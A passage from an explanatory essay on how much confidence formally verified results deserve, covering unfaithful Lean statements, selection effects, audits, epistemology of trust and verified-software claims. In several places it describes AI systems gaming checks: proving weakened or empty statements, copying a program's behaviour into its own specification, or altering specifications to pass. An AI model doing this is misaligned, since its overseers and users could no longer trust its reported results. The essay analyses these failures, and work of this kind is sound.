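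*Гипотеза Римана* reports that both tools matched all five main theorems in the files, including those about Dirichlet L-functions, to their target statements. For the Riemann hypothesis itself, the target was a definition that people had published and used long before. The other four theorems deserve the same confidence only if people reviewed their targets as carefully.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on November 22. The listing is not evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

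### How much is left for people to read

The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, but many other formal proofs leave little to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that finds the parts of a project that can affect a theorem's meaning. It starts from the theorem's statement and keeps every definition the statement uses, every definition those definitions use, and so on. It drops anything that appears only in a proof, because the kernel checks proofs. It also keeps any axioms the project has added. If everything that remains is faithful, and so is Mathlib, then the theorem is faithful.

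They tried it on six projects. These are some of the results:

| Theorem | Declarations it depends on | Left to review |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the prime number theorem | 309 | 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 1,963 | 5 |
| A theorem on Brownian motion | 227 | 14 |
| Wick's theorem, from quantum physics | 196 | 94 |
| A cost limit for a digital signature scheme | 23 | 20 |

The counts leave out Mathlib, which Yanahama and Sannai treat as trustworthy. In three mathematical projects made up mostly of proofs, between 1% and 6% of the declarations were left for people to read, on average. In the digital signature project, which is mostly definitions, 73% were left. A claim about software or cryptography usually needs many definitions of its own, so people may have much more to read than they would for a famous theorem.

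These figures count declarations, not reviewing time. One difficult definition can take longer to check than fifty easy ones, and Yanahama and Sannai didn't measure how long their reviewers would need.

### When the definitions are new

Unlike the definitions in the Riemann hypothesis, definitions that an AI wrote the same week as the proof have no history of use. Nobody has derived known results from them, and there is no earlier version to compare them with. Definitions also tend to be the weakest part of an AI's work. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) describes an expert review of a largely AI-written formalization, in which the AI struggled most with definitions and introduced dozens of often unnecessary ones. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites ShadowBench, a test in which the best AI agent's code compiled for 61.8% of research-level statements but had the right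 meaning for only 11.2%.

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results in mathematics and computer science with complete Lean proofs. It kept the statements in separate files and supplied settings for Comparator with a second kernel. Kallel and El Louadi found that the statements took up about 0.26% of the Lean code, so an auditor had little to read. But the statements contained 218 definitions of their own. The file for a result that matters to cryptography had 40, including its own definitions of a Turing machine and of NP, a basic class of computational problems.

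The project's own record listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this to mean that no human expert had checked the statements, though they accept that the label doesn't prove nobody had read them.

One of the ten results was a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes about when an algebra built from a group determines the group. Within a day, a critique claimed that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the critique, others found an apparent error in it, and the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later.

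Reading the formal statement could probably have settled this objection, though Kallel and El Louadi think otherwise. By their own account, the statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has checked that the groups have that property, and the critique can be right only if the check was faulty.

The other definitions are more worrying. The statement has 22 definitions of its own in 223 lines. One of them, for a condition called property (T), considers only Hilbert spaces up to a certain size in Lean's hierarchy of types, and only an expert can tell whether that changes the meaning. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right specialist could read the file in an afternoon but would need days to confirm that the definitions together express Connes's conjecture. Few people know both this area of mathematics and Lean well enough to do it.

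## How much confidence is justified

When no specialist has read a formal statement, a non-expert can still estimate how likely it is to be faithful from the share of similar statements that are faithful. This estimate can be too high for announced results, because announcements cover only the statements that an AI managed to prove, and those can be less likely to be faithful than average.

Suppose an AI writes formal statements of 1,000 open problems, 900 of them faithful, and then tries to prove them all. It proves only 20% of the faithful statements, or 180, because the problems are hard. It proves 80% of the unfaithful ones, or 80, because the mistakes made most of them easy. Of the 260 statements that now have proofs, 180 are faithful. Learning that the AI has proved a statement therefore lowers the chance that it is faithful from 90% to about 69%.

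The general formula is:

```
P(faithful | proved) = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)
```

Here q is the share of statements that are faithful, a is the chance that the AI proves a faithful one, and b is the chance that it proves an unfaithful one. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Kind of statement | q | a | b | Chance that a proved statement is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
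| Hard open problem | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Known theorem, where mistakes usually leave the statement provable | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Known theorem, where mistakes usually make the statement false | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 98% |

When a theorem is already known, the AI can almost always prove a faithful formal statement of it. If the AI can also prove most unfaithful versions, a proof is only weak evidence that the statement is faithful. But if most unfaithful versions are false, a proof should make you more confident, because the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove them.

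For a given q, only the ratio of a to b matters. In the first row the AI is four times as likely to prove an unfaithful statement as a faithful one, so odds of 9 to 1 in favour of faithfulness fall to 9 to 4.

A value of 0.8 for b may be too pessimistic. In the random sample from Formal Conjectures, only three of the 14 unfaithful statements were weaker than the intended claim, which suggests a value of about 0.2. But the value of a can also be far below 0.2. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI agent that tried all 353 Erdős problems then in that collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. If a is 0.025 and b is 0.2, the chance of faithfulness falls to 53%. Newer AIs solve more of these problems, so a is probably higher now.

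### Statements that other AIs have already tried

The selection effect is weaker for a statement that has already survived some attempts. *Formal Conjectures* reports that AIs periodically try every problem in the collection, and that each result either solves the problem or leads people to revise the statement.

In the example with 1,000 statements, the first attempt exposes 80 unfaithful ones, which people can repair. Of the 740 statements that still have no proof, 720 are faithful (97%) and 20 are unfaithful. Suppose a stronger AI later proves 20% of the faithful ones and 80% of the unfaithful ones. That gives 144 proofs of faithful statements and 16 of unfaithful ones, so 90% of the new proofs are of faithful statements, instead of 69%.

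It helps to know whether other AIs have tried and failed to prove the same formal statement. If the AI that found the proof also wrote the statement last week, there are no earlier attempts.

It also helps to know how many problems the AI attempted. Kallel and El Louadi point out that when OpenAI released ten results in August, it reported a cost of under $2,000 per problem but not how many problems it had tried. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how often the AI succeeds. They want companies to report every problem attempted or abandoned, and how the problems were chosen.

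### What an audit adds

Suppose someone audits the 260 statements with proofs, catching 80% of the unfaithful ones and wrongly rejecting 5% of the faithful ones. Then 171 faithful statements and 16 unfaithful ones pass, so a statement that passes has about a 91% chance of being faithful. Even this imperfect audit more than makes up for the selection effect.

*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) offers some evidence on whether 80% is a reasonable figure for an AI auditor. The study used competition problems that have one correct answer and attempted to prove each formal statement with two different answers. If both proofs pass, the statement must be unfaithful, because a faithful one would allow only one answer. This test found 225 unfaithful statements among translations by three freely downloadable models, and two AI judges then assessed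 them. Both judges called 187 (83%) unfaithful. Both called 17 faithful, but reversed their verdicts on all 17 when told that two answers had passed.

These statements all had a particular kind of error, so the 83% may not hold for other statements. Both judges missed the error in 17 statements, and they presumably disagreed about the remaining 21. If so, each judge missed around 12% of the errors, and if their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the error in only about three statements, not 17.

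In the example, a second audit of the same quality would raise the chance that the formal statement is faithful from 91% to 98% if its mistakes were independent of the first audit's, but would not raise it at all if both audits made the same mistakes.

Agreement between auditors can justify some additional confidence even when they aren't independent. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady rejects the general principle that non-independent opinions add nothing to one another. A second auditor who read the first one's report before agreeing with it might have spotted a bad argument if there had been one.

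Auditors may also have checked different things. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns that many favourable reports can make a question look settled when it isn't, and that readers need to know which arguments each reviewer reconstructed. Five reviews of a written proof don't support the formal statement if no reviewer looked at the Lean code.

### If the statement turns out to be wrong

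A proof of an unfaithful statement is usually no evidence against the informal claim. The payments company's theorem doesn't show whether customers can overdraw, so someone who learns of the mistake should go back to what they believed before the announcement.

This means that the claim is more likely to be true than the formal statement is to be faithful. If p is the chance you gave the claim beforehand, and F is the chance that the proved statement is faithful, then:

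```
P(claim is true) = F + (1 − F) × p
```

Suppose experts thought a conjecture was as likely to be true as false. With F at 69%, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to about 85%. With F at 91%, after the audit, the chance rises to about 96%.

The value of p also limits a, because nobody can prove a faithful statement of a false claim. If experts gave each claim in a group only a 10% chance of being true, even a perfect prover would prove at most 10% of the faithful statements. With a at 0.1 and the other inputs unchanged, F is 53%, and the chance that the claim is true is about 58%. Auditing the statement therefore matters more when an announcement contradicts what most experts believed than when it confirms it.

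The rule about going back to your earlier belief has exceptions. If the formal statement is unfaithful because it is stronger than the informal claim, a proof of it still establishes the claim. If the AI weakened the statement after failing to prove a faithful version, that failure is a small reason to doubt the claim.

### Must a person understand the question?

Some people would say that no calculation can justify relying on a statement that nobody has read. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that a human should check the question and leave the answer to the machine. Most people cannot follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is short enough for them to understand what was proved. Miranda thinks a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. That is true if people believe the statement, but someone who knows about the mistake is no worse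 off.

Kallel and El Louadi take a more general argument from a 1988 paper by the philosopher James Fetzer. A machine can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so someone always has to judge directly whether the code means what the informal question means, and they conclude that this has to be a human. They add that people used to do some of this checking without realizing it, because anyone who followed a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it and would probably have noticed if the theorem made no sense. Now that Lean checks the lines, someone has to read the statement separately.

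*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a way to make that job easier. An AI agent restates the theorem in simpler formal terms, and the kernel checks that the original implies the restatement. Someone still has to be able to read the restatement, which may leave something out but can't go beyond what the AI proved. If the payments company had asked for a restatement that covered negative numbers, the kernel would have rejected it, because the `Nat` theorem doesn't imply it.

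An AI can also judge directly whether a statement matches a claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that "a person or an agent" must make this comparison, which seems right.

Human readers also miss things. Kallel and El Louadi's own example is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says how densely equal spheres can fill space. The project was famously careful. In 2017 someone noticed a detail in how its leader, Thomas Hales, had put the result:

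```
density within a ball of radius r  ≤  π/√18 + c/r
```

The intended claim has one constant c for all packings, but the version proved lets c depend on the packing. This error in the order of quantifiers does little harm, because for any one packing c/r still goes to zero as r grows, which is enough for the usual form of the conjecture. But it went uncorrected through years of expert attention.

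*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) argues that nobody can prove by deduction that a formal statement represents a theorem well. Instead, people gather evidence that it does until gathering more isn't worth the effort. The paper describes an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, that defined "prime" so that no number qualified. The formal theorem was therefore true only because it applied to no numbers.

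A specialist's reading is therefore very good evidence, but of the same general kind as tests and AI audits. Specialists can still catch problems that those miss. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formalization in kinetic theory, the study of gases as moving particles, in which human reviewers found a statement that was true only for trivial reasons.

### Is a good record enough?

Almost everyone relies on claims they can't check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this is rational, because you can have good reasons to believe something if you have good reasons to think someone else does, even though you may be unable to understand their reasons. You would often do worse by trying to work the matter out yourself.

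Hardwig's main example is a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. If knowing something requires personally holding all the evidence, then not even the people who did the experiment knew its result.

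This kind of trust depends on what you know about the source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines you sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A company that vouches for a formal statement none of its staff have read is like the blindfolded speaker. But if the speaker has an earpiece connected to a camera that recognizes cars, whether you should believe the descriptions depends on how accurate the camera has been.

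Philosophers had a related argument about computers after 1977, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove the four colour theorem. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their program had to check 1,834 cases, far too many to do by hand. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe two views of it:

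- Thomas Tymoczko thought that anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on the reliability of a piece of equipment, as scientists do with their instruments.
- Tyler Burge thought that the program did the same reasoning that Appel and Haken would have done, only faster, so relying on it was more like relying on your own memory.

Duede and Davey agree with Burge and extend his view to proof checkers. In their view, people understand how a checker works, so it can give them mathematical knowledge even if they understand neither the AI that found the proof nor the proof itself. A good record gives people some reason to believe a source that nobody understands, but Duede and Davey don't count that belief as mathematical knowledge.

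An AI auditor is such a source. By this standard, a non-expert who relies on one may lack mathematical knowledge of the result, even though Lean checked the proof. But most decisions don't need mathematical knowledge. For example, a doctor can treat a fever knowing only that the thermometer has been reliable in the past.

Hardwig's own argument raises a serious difficulty for this position. He says that a chain of trust "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". If a reader trusts a company, which trusts an AI auditor, one could say that the chain ends with the AI, which has the evidence because it has read both the paper and the code. But the reader would still need a reason to think that the AI judges such evidence well, and the best reason would be that people had compared a sample of its verdicts with the right answers. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*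 disputes Hardwig's further claim that testimony isn't itself evidence, but even if testimony is evidence, the reader would still need that sample.

If specialists read 300 randomly chosen statements and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Because of the selection effect, the sample has to come from statements that AIs proved and people announced. It also has to come from the same area of mathematics as the statement in question, since a good record on school competition problems is weak evidence about von Neumann algebras.

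A good enough record would justify relying on a statement that no person had read. For hard research problems, nobody has published one yet.

### Is acceptance a social matter?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof alone does little to make a theorem believable. A mathematician explains the proof to a colleague, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If the proof survives, other people restate the theorem in their own terms, generalize it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other subjects. Mathematicians come to believe the theorem through this process. The paper was arguing against the formal verification of software, which they thought would fail because nobody would want to read the proofs.

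DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in November 2026, in the paper on OpenAI's 722 manuscripts that also questioned the value of unreadable proofs. DeMillo and Lipton now apply it to mathematics as well. One of their examples is Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces:

```
corners − edges + faces = 2
```

Euler's formula says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow space inside gives 4. Euler had assumed that a solid has no holes or cavities, and mathematicians argued for about another hundred years before settling on a definition that excluded such shapes. A proof checker using Euler's idea of a solid would not have started that argument. DeMillo and Lipton want AI companies to submit a result to a meeting of the American Mathematical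 Society, and to send someone who can defend its definitions and answer questions from the audience.

The best recent evidence for their view is a comparison by Kallel and El Louadi. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and explained which known ideas it used. Other mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. The counterexample to Connes's conjecture, released in August, came with a complete Lean proof, but people were still arguing about it four weeks later. In these cases, experts' explanations did more to get a result accepted than a formal proof did. Two cases can't show that this is typical, and Kallel and El Louadi chose them because they are well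 documented.

The Euler example is less relevant to most announcements because it concerns a concept that nobody had yet defined precisely, whereas mathematicians usually agree on the definitions in a well-known conjecture. DeMillo and Lipton also overstate the lesson of the Collatz "disproof" by attributing it to blind spots that two kernels shared. The two bugs were unrelated.

A defender of certificates can also point out that the social process makes mistakes. De Millo and colleagues mention Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. A proof checker would have rejected it at once. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier for a real program would never print "VERIFIED", but Lean has since accepted proofs millions of lines long. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered their 1979 paper in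 a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought it contrasted a sensible approach that ignored verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

DeMillo and Lipton themselves accept that a Lean check, like public discussion and later use, gives some grounds for believing a result. If so, a certificate can justify some confidence before mathematicians have absorbed the result. People can also rely on both certificates and social acceptance. With the Riemann hypothesis, experts discussed the statement and the checkers, and accepted the result without reading the proof.

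### Klowden and Tao's rule

Klowden and Tao (2026) take a position between these in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. Tanya Klowden comes from the study of art, and Terence Tao is a mathematician who uses Lean. They expect machines to take over much of proof checking but say some human review has to remain.

One example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is more than 2. People often say "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but in Lean the natural numbers include 0. An AI could then set a to 0 and b equal to c, and produce a valid proof that this version of the theorem is false.

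Experienced mathematicians can often tell that an argument is suspicious before they find the mistake, which Klowden and Tao compare to noticing a bad smell. They warn that an AI trained only to satisfy a checker may produce "odorless" proofs, which give readers neither this warning nor much insight. Non-experts never had this ability, but they have benefited from experts who do.

Klowden and Tao suggest a rule for the next few years, borrowed from computer security, where a "blue team" builds things and a "red team" tests them. They think it is fairly safe to let AI look for errors in human work, but unsafe to trust it to build anything that the red team can't check. The red team can include software such as Lean.

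Lean is good at checking a proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement says what it was meant to say. Under Klowden and Tao's rule, an AI may therefore write a proof that nobody could read, but it shouldn't write a statement that nobody can audit. This seems the best policy for now because AI auditors don't yet have a track record to rely on. Klowden and Tao base the rule on the unreliability of current tools, so a good record would be a reason to relax it.

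### What each grade of evidence can support

How much confidence you need in a claim depends on what you would do if you believed it. Suppose that acting on a false claim would do nine times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good. Acting is then worthwhile only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. In the earlier example, the claim was 85% likely to be true with the unaudited proof and 96% with the audited one, so only the audited proof would justify acting. If you could easily reverse the decision, 85% might be enough.

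Kallel and El Louadi propose four levels of assurance:

1. The kernel has checked the proof.
2. The statements are also in separate files, ready for someone to audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that the statement matches the informal question.

They put OpenAI's August release at level 2 and the unit distance result, in effect, at level 4. The scale is useful, but a result doesn't get a higher level for having an AI audit, or for having a statement that people were using before anyone had a proof.

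The table below allows for both. The grades are judgements and assume that the formal statement is meant to express the claim in the headline. "Fully checked" means that a current version of Comparator has accepted the proof with a second kernel switched on. The decisions in the table depend on the mathematics alone.

| Evidence | What a non-expert may believe | What decisions it can bear |
|---|---|---|
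| The code compiled on the author's computer, and nobody has read the statement | Someone may have proved something. Your view of the claim should hardly change. | Whether to ask questions or wait for more news |
| Fully checked, but nobody has audited the statement | The formal statement is almost certainly a theorem. For a hard open problem, there is a real chance that it isn't the announced one. | Whether to pay for an audit, or try the idea in work that is easy to undo |
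| Fully checked, and an AI from another developer has audited the statement and published its findings | The claim is probably true, with less confidence if it has many new definitions or contradicts what experts expected | Choosing what to research next, or making plans that you can reverse |
| Fully checked, and a named specialist with no stake in the result has read the statement and all its new definitions | The claim is very likely true | Building other research on it, or committing substantial money |
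| Standard statement that people had reviewed and used before the proof existed, with the proof independently rebuilt and accepted by several kernels | The claim is about as certain as an established theorem in a textbook | Any decision that an established theorem could bear, including one that is hard to reverse |

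## Verification offered as a safety assurance

Companies also use formal verification to support claims that a product is safe. No theorem states "this system is safe", so somebody has to make three choices before there is anything to prove:

- a specification, which is the formal statement of what the system is supposed to do
- an environment model, meaning what the proof assumes about the users, data and machines that the system will meet
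- a boundary between the parts that the proof covers and the parts that it doesn't

A gap in any of these can do more harm than a gap in a mathematical theorem. Attackers have a reason to look for cases that a security rule omits, and ordinary users can run into them by accident.

### An access rule with a missing case

Imagine a hospital that tells patients: nobody outside the team treating you can see your record, and this is formally verified. The Lean file contains this:

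```
inductive Action where
  | read
  | copy

def allowed (treating : Bool) : Action → Bool
  | .read => treating
  | .copy => true

theorem outsiders_cannot_read : allowed false .read = false := rfl
```

The first part lists two actions, reading a record on screen and copying it to a file. The second part is the access rule. Only someone treating the patient may read the record, but anyone may copy it, because the billing department needs copies. The theorem is that someone who isn't treating the patient can't read the record, and `rfl` has Lean work out both sides and confirm they are equal.

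The theorem is true, but an outsider can copy the record and read the copy. Patients assumed that the promise covered copying. A theorem that matched the promise would cover every action:

```
theorem outsiders_get_nothing (a : Action) : allowed false a = false
```

This is false when the action is `copy`, so nobody can prove it until the hospital changes the rule.

Even if the hospital changes the rule and proves the stronger theorem, a nurse who left the ward on Monday can still read records until Friday if that is when someone updates the staff list. The proof takes the value of `treating` as given, so the accuracy of the staff list is an assumption in the environment model. If a web page fetches records without checking `allowed`, that page is outside the boundary and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

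Buying verified software doesn't remove these problems. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used Lean to verify Cedar, its engine for applying access rules, as de Moura mentions in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* A proof about such an engine can show that it applies each customer's rules correctly, including any rule that lets everyone copy records.

### Specifications written by AI

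An AI that writes a program can also write its specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how well this works when nobody knows in advance whether the program is correct. They used 500 programming contest problems, with 500 correct programs and 903 wrong ones, all originally written by people. Three AI models received each problem in ordinary language along with a program, and wrote a specification. Frama-C, a verification tool for the programming language C, then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the specification matches the problem, the proof should fail for every wrong program.

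| Model that wrote the specification | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Share of passing programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 | 33 of 903 | 79% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 | 69 of 903 | 53% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 | 83 of 903 | 47% |

The last column follows from the other two. Before any check, 36% of the programs were correct. Among programs that passed, 79% were correct with GPT-5.5 but only 47% with GPT-5.4-mini, so more than half of the programs "verified" with GPT-5.4-mini were wrong. The benchmark has unusually many wrong programs. If half of them had been correct, a program that passed with GPT-5.5 would have had about an 87% chance of being correct.

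Wang and colleagues attribute 74 of the 185 passes by wrong programs to specifications too weak to exclude the mistake. In the other 111, the program misled the AI, which wrote the program's wrong behaviour into the specification.

It is easy to see how this happens when the AI sees only the program. In one problem, a shape starts as a single cell, and each step adds every cell that shares a side with it. The task is to count the cells at stage n. GPT-5.5 read a correct program and wrote a specification that repeats it:

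```
program:         return    2*n*(n-1) + 1
specification:   result == 2*n*(n-1) + 1
```

Frama-C accepted this immediately, but it would have accepted a wrong formula just as readily if the same formula had appeared in both lines. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it described how the shape grows, which is much closer to the original question. But Frama-C couldn't prove that the program's formula follows from this more informative specification.

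For each model, only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that both matched the problem and exposed the mistake. This may understate what current AI can do, because the researchers switched off the models' thinking mode. The automatic classification also gave no verdict on 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications, many of which were complex. Still, an informal method called HoarePrompt, in which an AI reasons about the program in ordinary language, was better at predicting which programs were correct. The study therefore gives no reason to assume that a formal check is better than an informal one.

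*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another low success rate. Six models, the newest from late 2025, wrote specifications for 164 small programming tasks in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28%. But a specification counted as a success only if an AI could also prove that it accepted every correct example. Even for specifications written by human experts, the best model completed those proofs for only 30% of the tasks. The 28% therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs as well as the quality of the specifications, and the other 72% were not necessarily unfaithful.

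Tests that check only outputs can also miss a bad specification. A specification normally has a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the required output. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example whose postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. Every program meets such a specification, because the specification requires nothing for the inputs people will actually use. The researchers built this example on purpose, so it doesn't show how often AI makes the mistake.

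*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and that researchers should look for easy ways to ask, such as showing test cases. Some systems avoid the problem by taking the specification as fixed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that writes verified programs and checks that the AI hasn't altered the specification or found an empty way to satisfy it. This stops the AI from cheating, but *AxDafny* still warns of misplaced confidence if the specification was wrong.

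### A bug in a program proved correct

De Moura, who created Lean, argues for verified software this way: "testing provides confidence. Proof provides a guarantee." A test tries some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. One of his examples is an encryption library that takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker could learn about the key by timing it. The library could pass every test of its output, but an attempt to prove that its timing doesn't depend on the key would fail and reveal the flaw.

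He also thinks that an AI can learn to satisfy any fixed set of tests, but that "a proof cannot be gamed". This is right if the specification is fixed and complete. In the encryption example, somebody had to think of timing and include it in the specification. An AI that writes its own specification can satisfy it by copying the program into it, as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

De Moura's main evidence is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote in Lean with little human guidance. The agents also proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data, which testing could not establish for every possible input.

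The theorem is narrower than "zlib is correct". Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem doesn't show that other programs can open the compressed files, so it matters that lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests. It covers decompression only for data that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

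In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip. He describes the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He removed the theorems and documentation so that his AI agent, Claude, wouldn't know the code was verified. Claude then fuzzed the program, running it more than 105 million times on altered and malformed files.

No memory errors were found in the verified code, but two bugs were found outside it. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved any theorems. That part didn't check the size recorded in a file, so a 156-byte file with an enormous recorded size could make the program run out of memory and crash.

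The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To read n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. The computer stores this sum as a number below 2⁶⁴, and a larger sum starts again from 0:

```
n       =  2^64 − 1
24 + n  =  2^64 + 23,  which the computer stores as 23
```

The program therefore reserved 23 bytes but could write far more than that into the reserved space. Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and Lean's 2026 release notes record a fix on April 14.

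Gopinathan considers the lack of memory errors in the verified code the more remarkable result, and that result supports de Moura's argument. But someone who heard that "the zip program is verified" would reasonably have expected it to open a ZIP file safely.

### "No hallucinations"

Companies also sell AI answers as verified. When Harmonic launched an app for its AI prover Aristotle in July 2025, it called Aristotle "hallucination-free". According to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*, Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, was more precise, guaranteeing no hallucinations within "quantitative reasoning domains", the only ones Aristotle supports.

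The guarantee rests on Lean, which checks Aristotle's proofs. If "hallucination" means a step in a proof that doesn't follow, Lean's check justifies the guarantee, apart from the small doubt about the kernel. But most users would also call it a hallucination if Aristotle correctly answered a question they didn't ask, and Lean's check doesn't rule that out.

Lean doesn't rule out a mistranslated problem. According to Harmonic's *One month in*, when someone enters a problem in ordinary language, Aristotle translates it into Lean, solves it, and returns the answer in both forms. Only the user could check the translation, and a user who can't read Lean has to rely on Aristotle's own explanation. Reviewers found an 11% error rate in Aristotle's textbook translations, which is hard to reconcile with "hallucination-free". Those translations had no proofs, though, and newer versions may do better.

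A more accurate claim would be that every proof Aristotle returns has passed Lean's check. Someone who writes the formal statement, or has a specialist confirm it, can get the full benefit of that check.

### Up to 99% accuracy

AWS sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's own rules, such as the conditions for a mortgage. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) doesn't name the test behind the figure in its title. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026.

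Other descriptions suggest different meanings. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) refers to accuracy "at detecting correct responses". The company's research paper, *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, reports more than 99% soundness on the company's own benchmarks. Soundness normally concerns whether the answers a checker approves are valid.

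Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. A checker that approves everything detects 100% of the correct answers, but it also approves all 100 wrong ones. A second checker approves only 200 answers, of which 198 are right. Its approvals are 99% reliable, although it detects only 22% of the correct answers. The second checker is far better for safety, but someone who reads "99% accuracy" can't tell which kind the figure describes. "Up to" also means that 99% is the best result, not the typical one.

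Whatever the figure measures, it compares answers with a formal version of the customer's rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the process, which works roughly like this:

1. The customer uploads a document, and an AI turns it into logical rules about a set of variables, such as credit score and size of deposit.
2. The service scores how well the rules match the document, and the customer reviews and tests them.
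3. When the chatbot answers a question, an AI translates the question and answer into the same variables.
4. A logic program works out whether the answer follows from the rules.

Only the last step is a proof. The customer is supposed to confirm the first translation, but the translation in step 3 happens while the chatbot is in use, when nobody has time to review it. According to the research paper, the service translates each text several times and checks that the versions are equivalent. Like repeated audits by one model, this check catches occasional mistakes but not a consistent misreading.

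AWS also discloses that the service ignores anything the variables don't cover. It might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if the rules mention doctor's notes but have no variable for whether a note is fake. The hospital had the same problem, and a customer could easily overlook it.

To find such gaps, the service generates situations that the rules permit and asks the customer whether they could really happen. The hospital's administrators might not notice anything wrong with the Lean code, but they would probably object to "a person who isn't treating the patient copies the record".

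Since June 2026 the service can also revise the rules until they pass the customer's tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This saves work but makes the tests more important, because if no test covers copying, the revised rules can pass every test and still let everyone copy.

Research on similar systems points to the same limits. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a program that translates an AI's reasoning into logic and checks each step. The program can prove that the translated reasoning follows from its premises, but not that the premises or the original text are correct. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) adds that even a logically valid answer can mislead. For example, if all employees can take parental leave, it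 follows that "employees with ten years' service can take parental leave", but a new employee who reads this will probably conclude, wrongly, that they can't.

### VIPER, three distributed systems and seL4

Disputes over what a proof guarantees a buyer predate AI-written code. In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a microprocessor for equipment whose failure could kill people, and its promoters described it as proved correct. Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had used a proof assistant to connect the chip's specification with a more detailed description of the design. But the machine-checked proof didn't extend to the circuits, and Cohn warned that a proof can only be about a model of a chip, not the physical chip.

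Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to sell VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991, arguing that it had been misled about the proof. Charter went out of business before the trial, so the court never decided what "proved correct" means in a sales claim.

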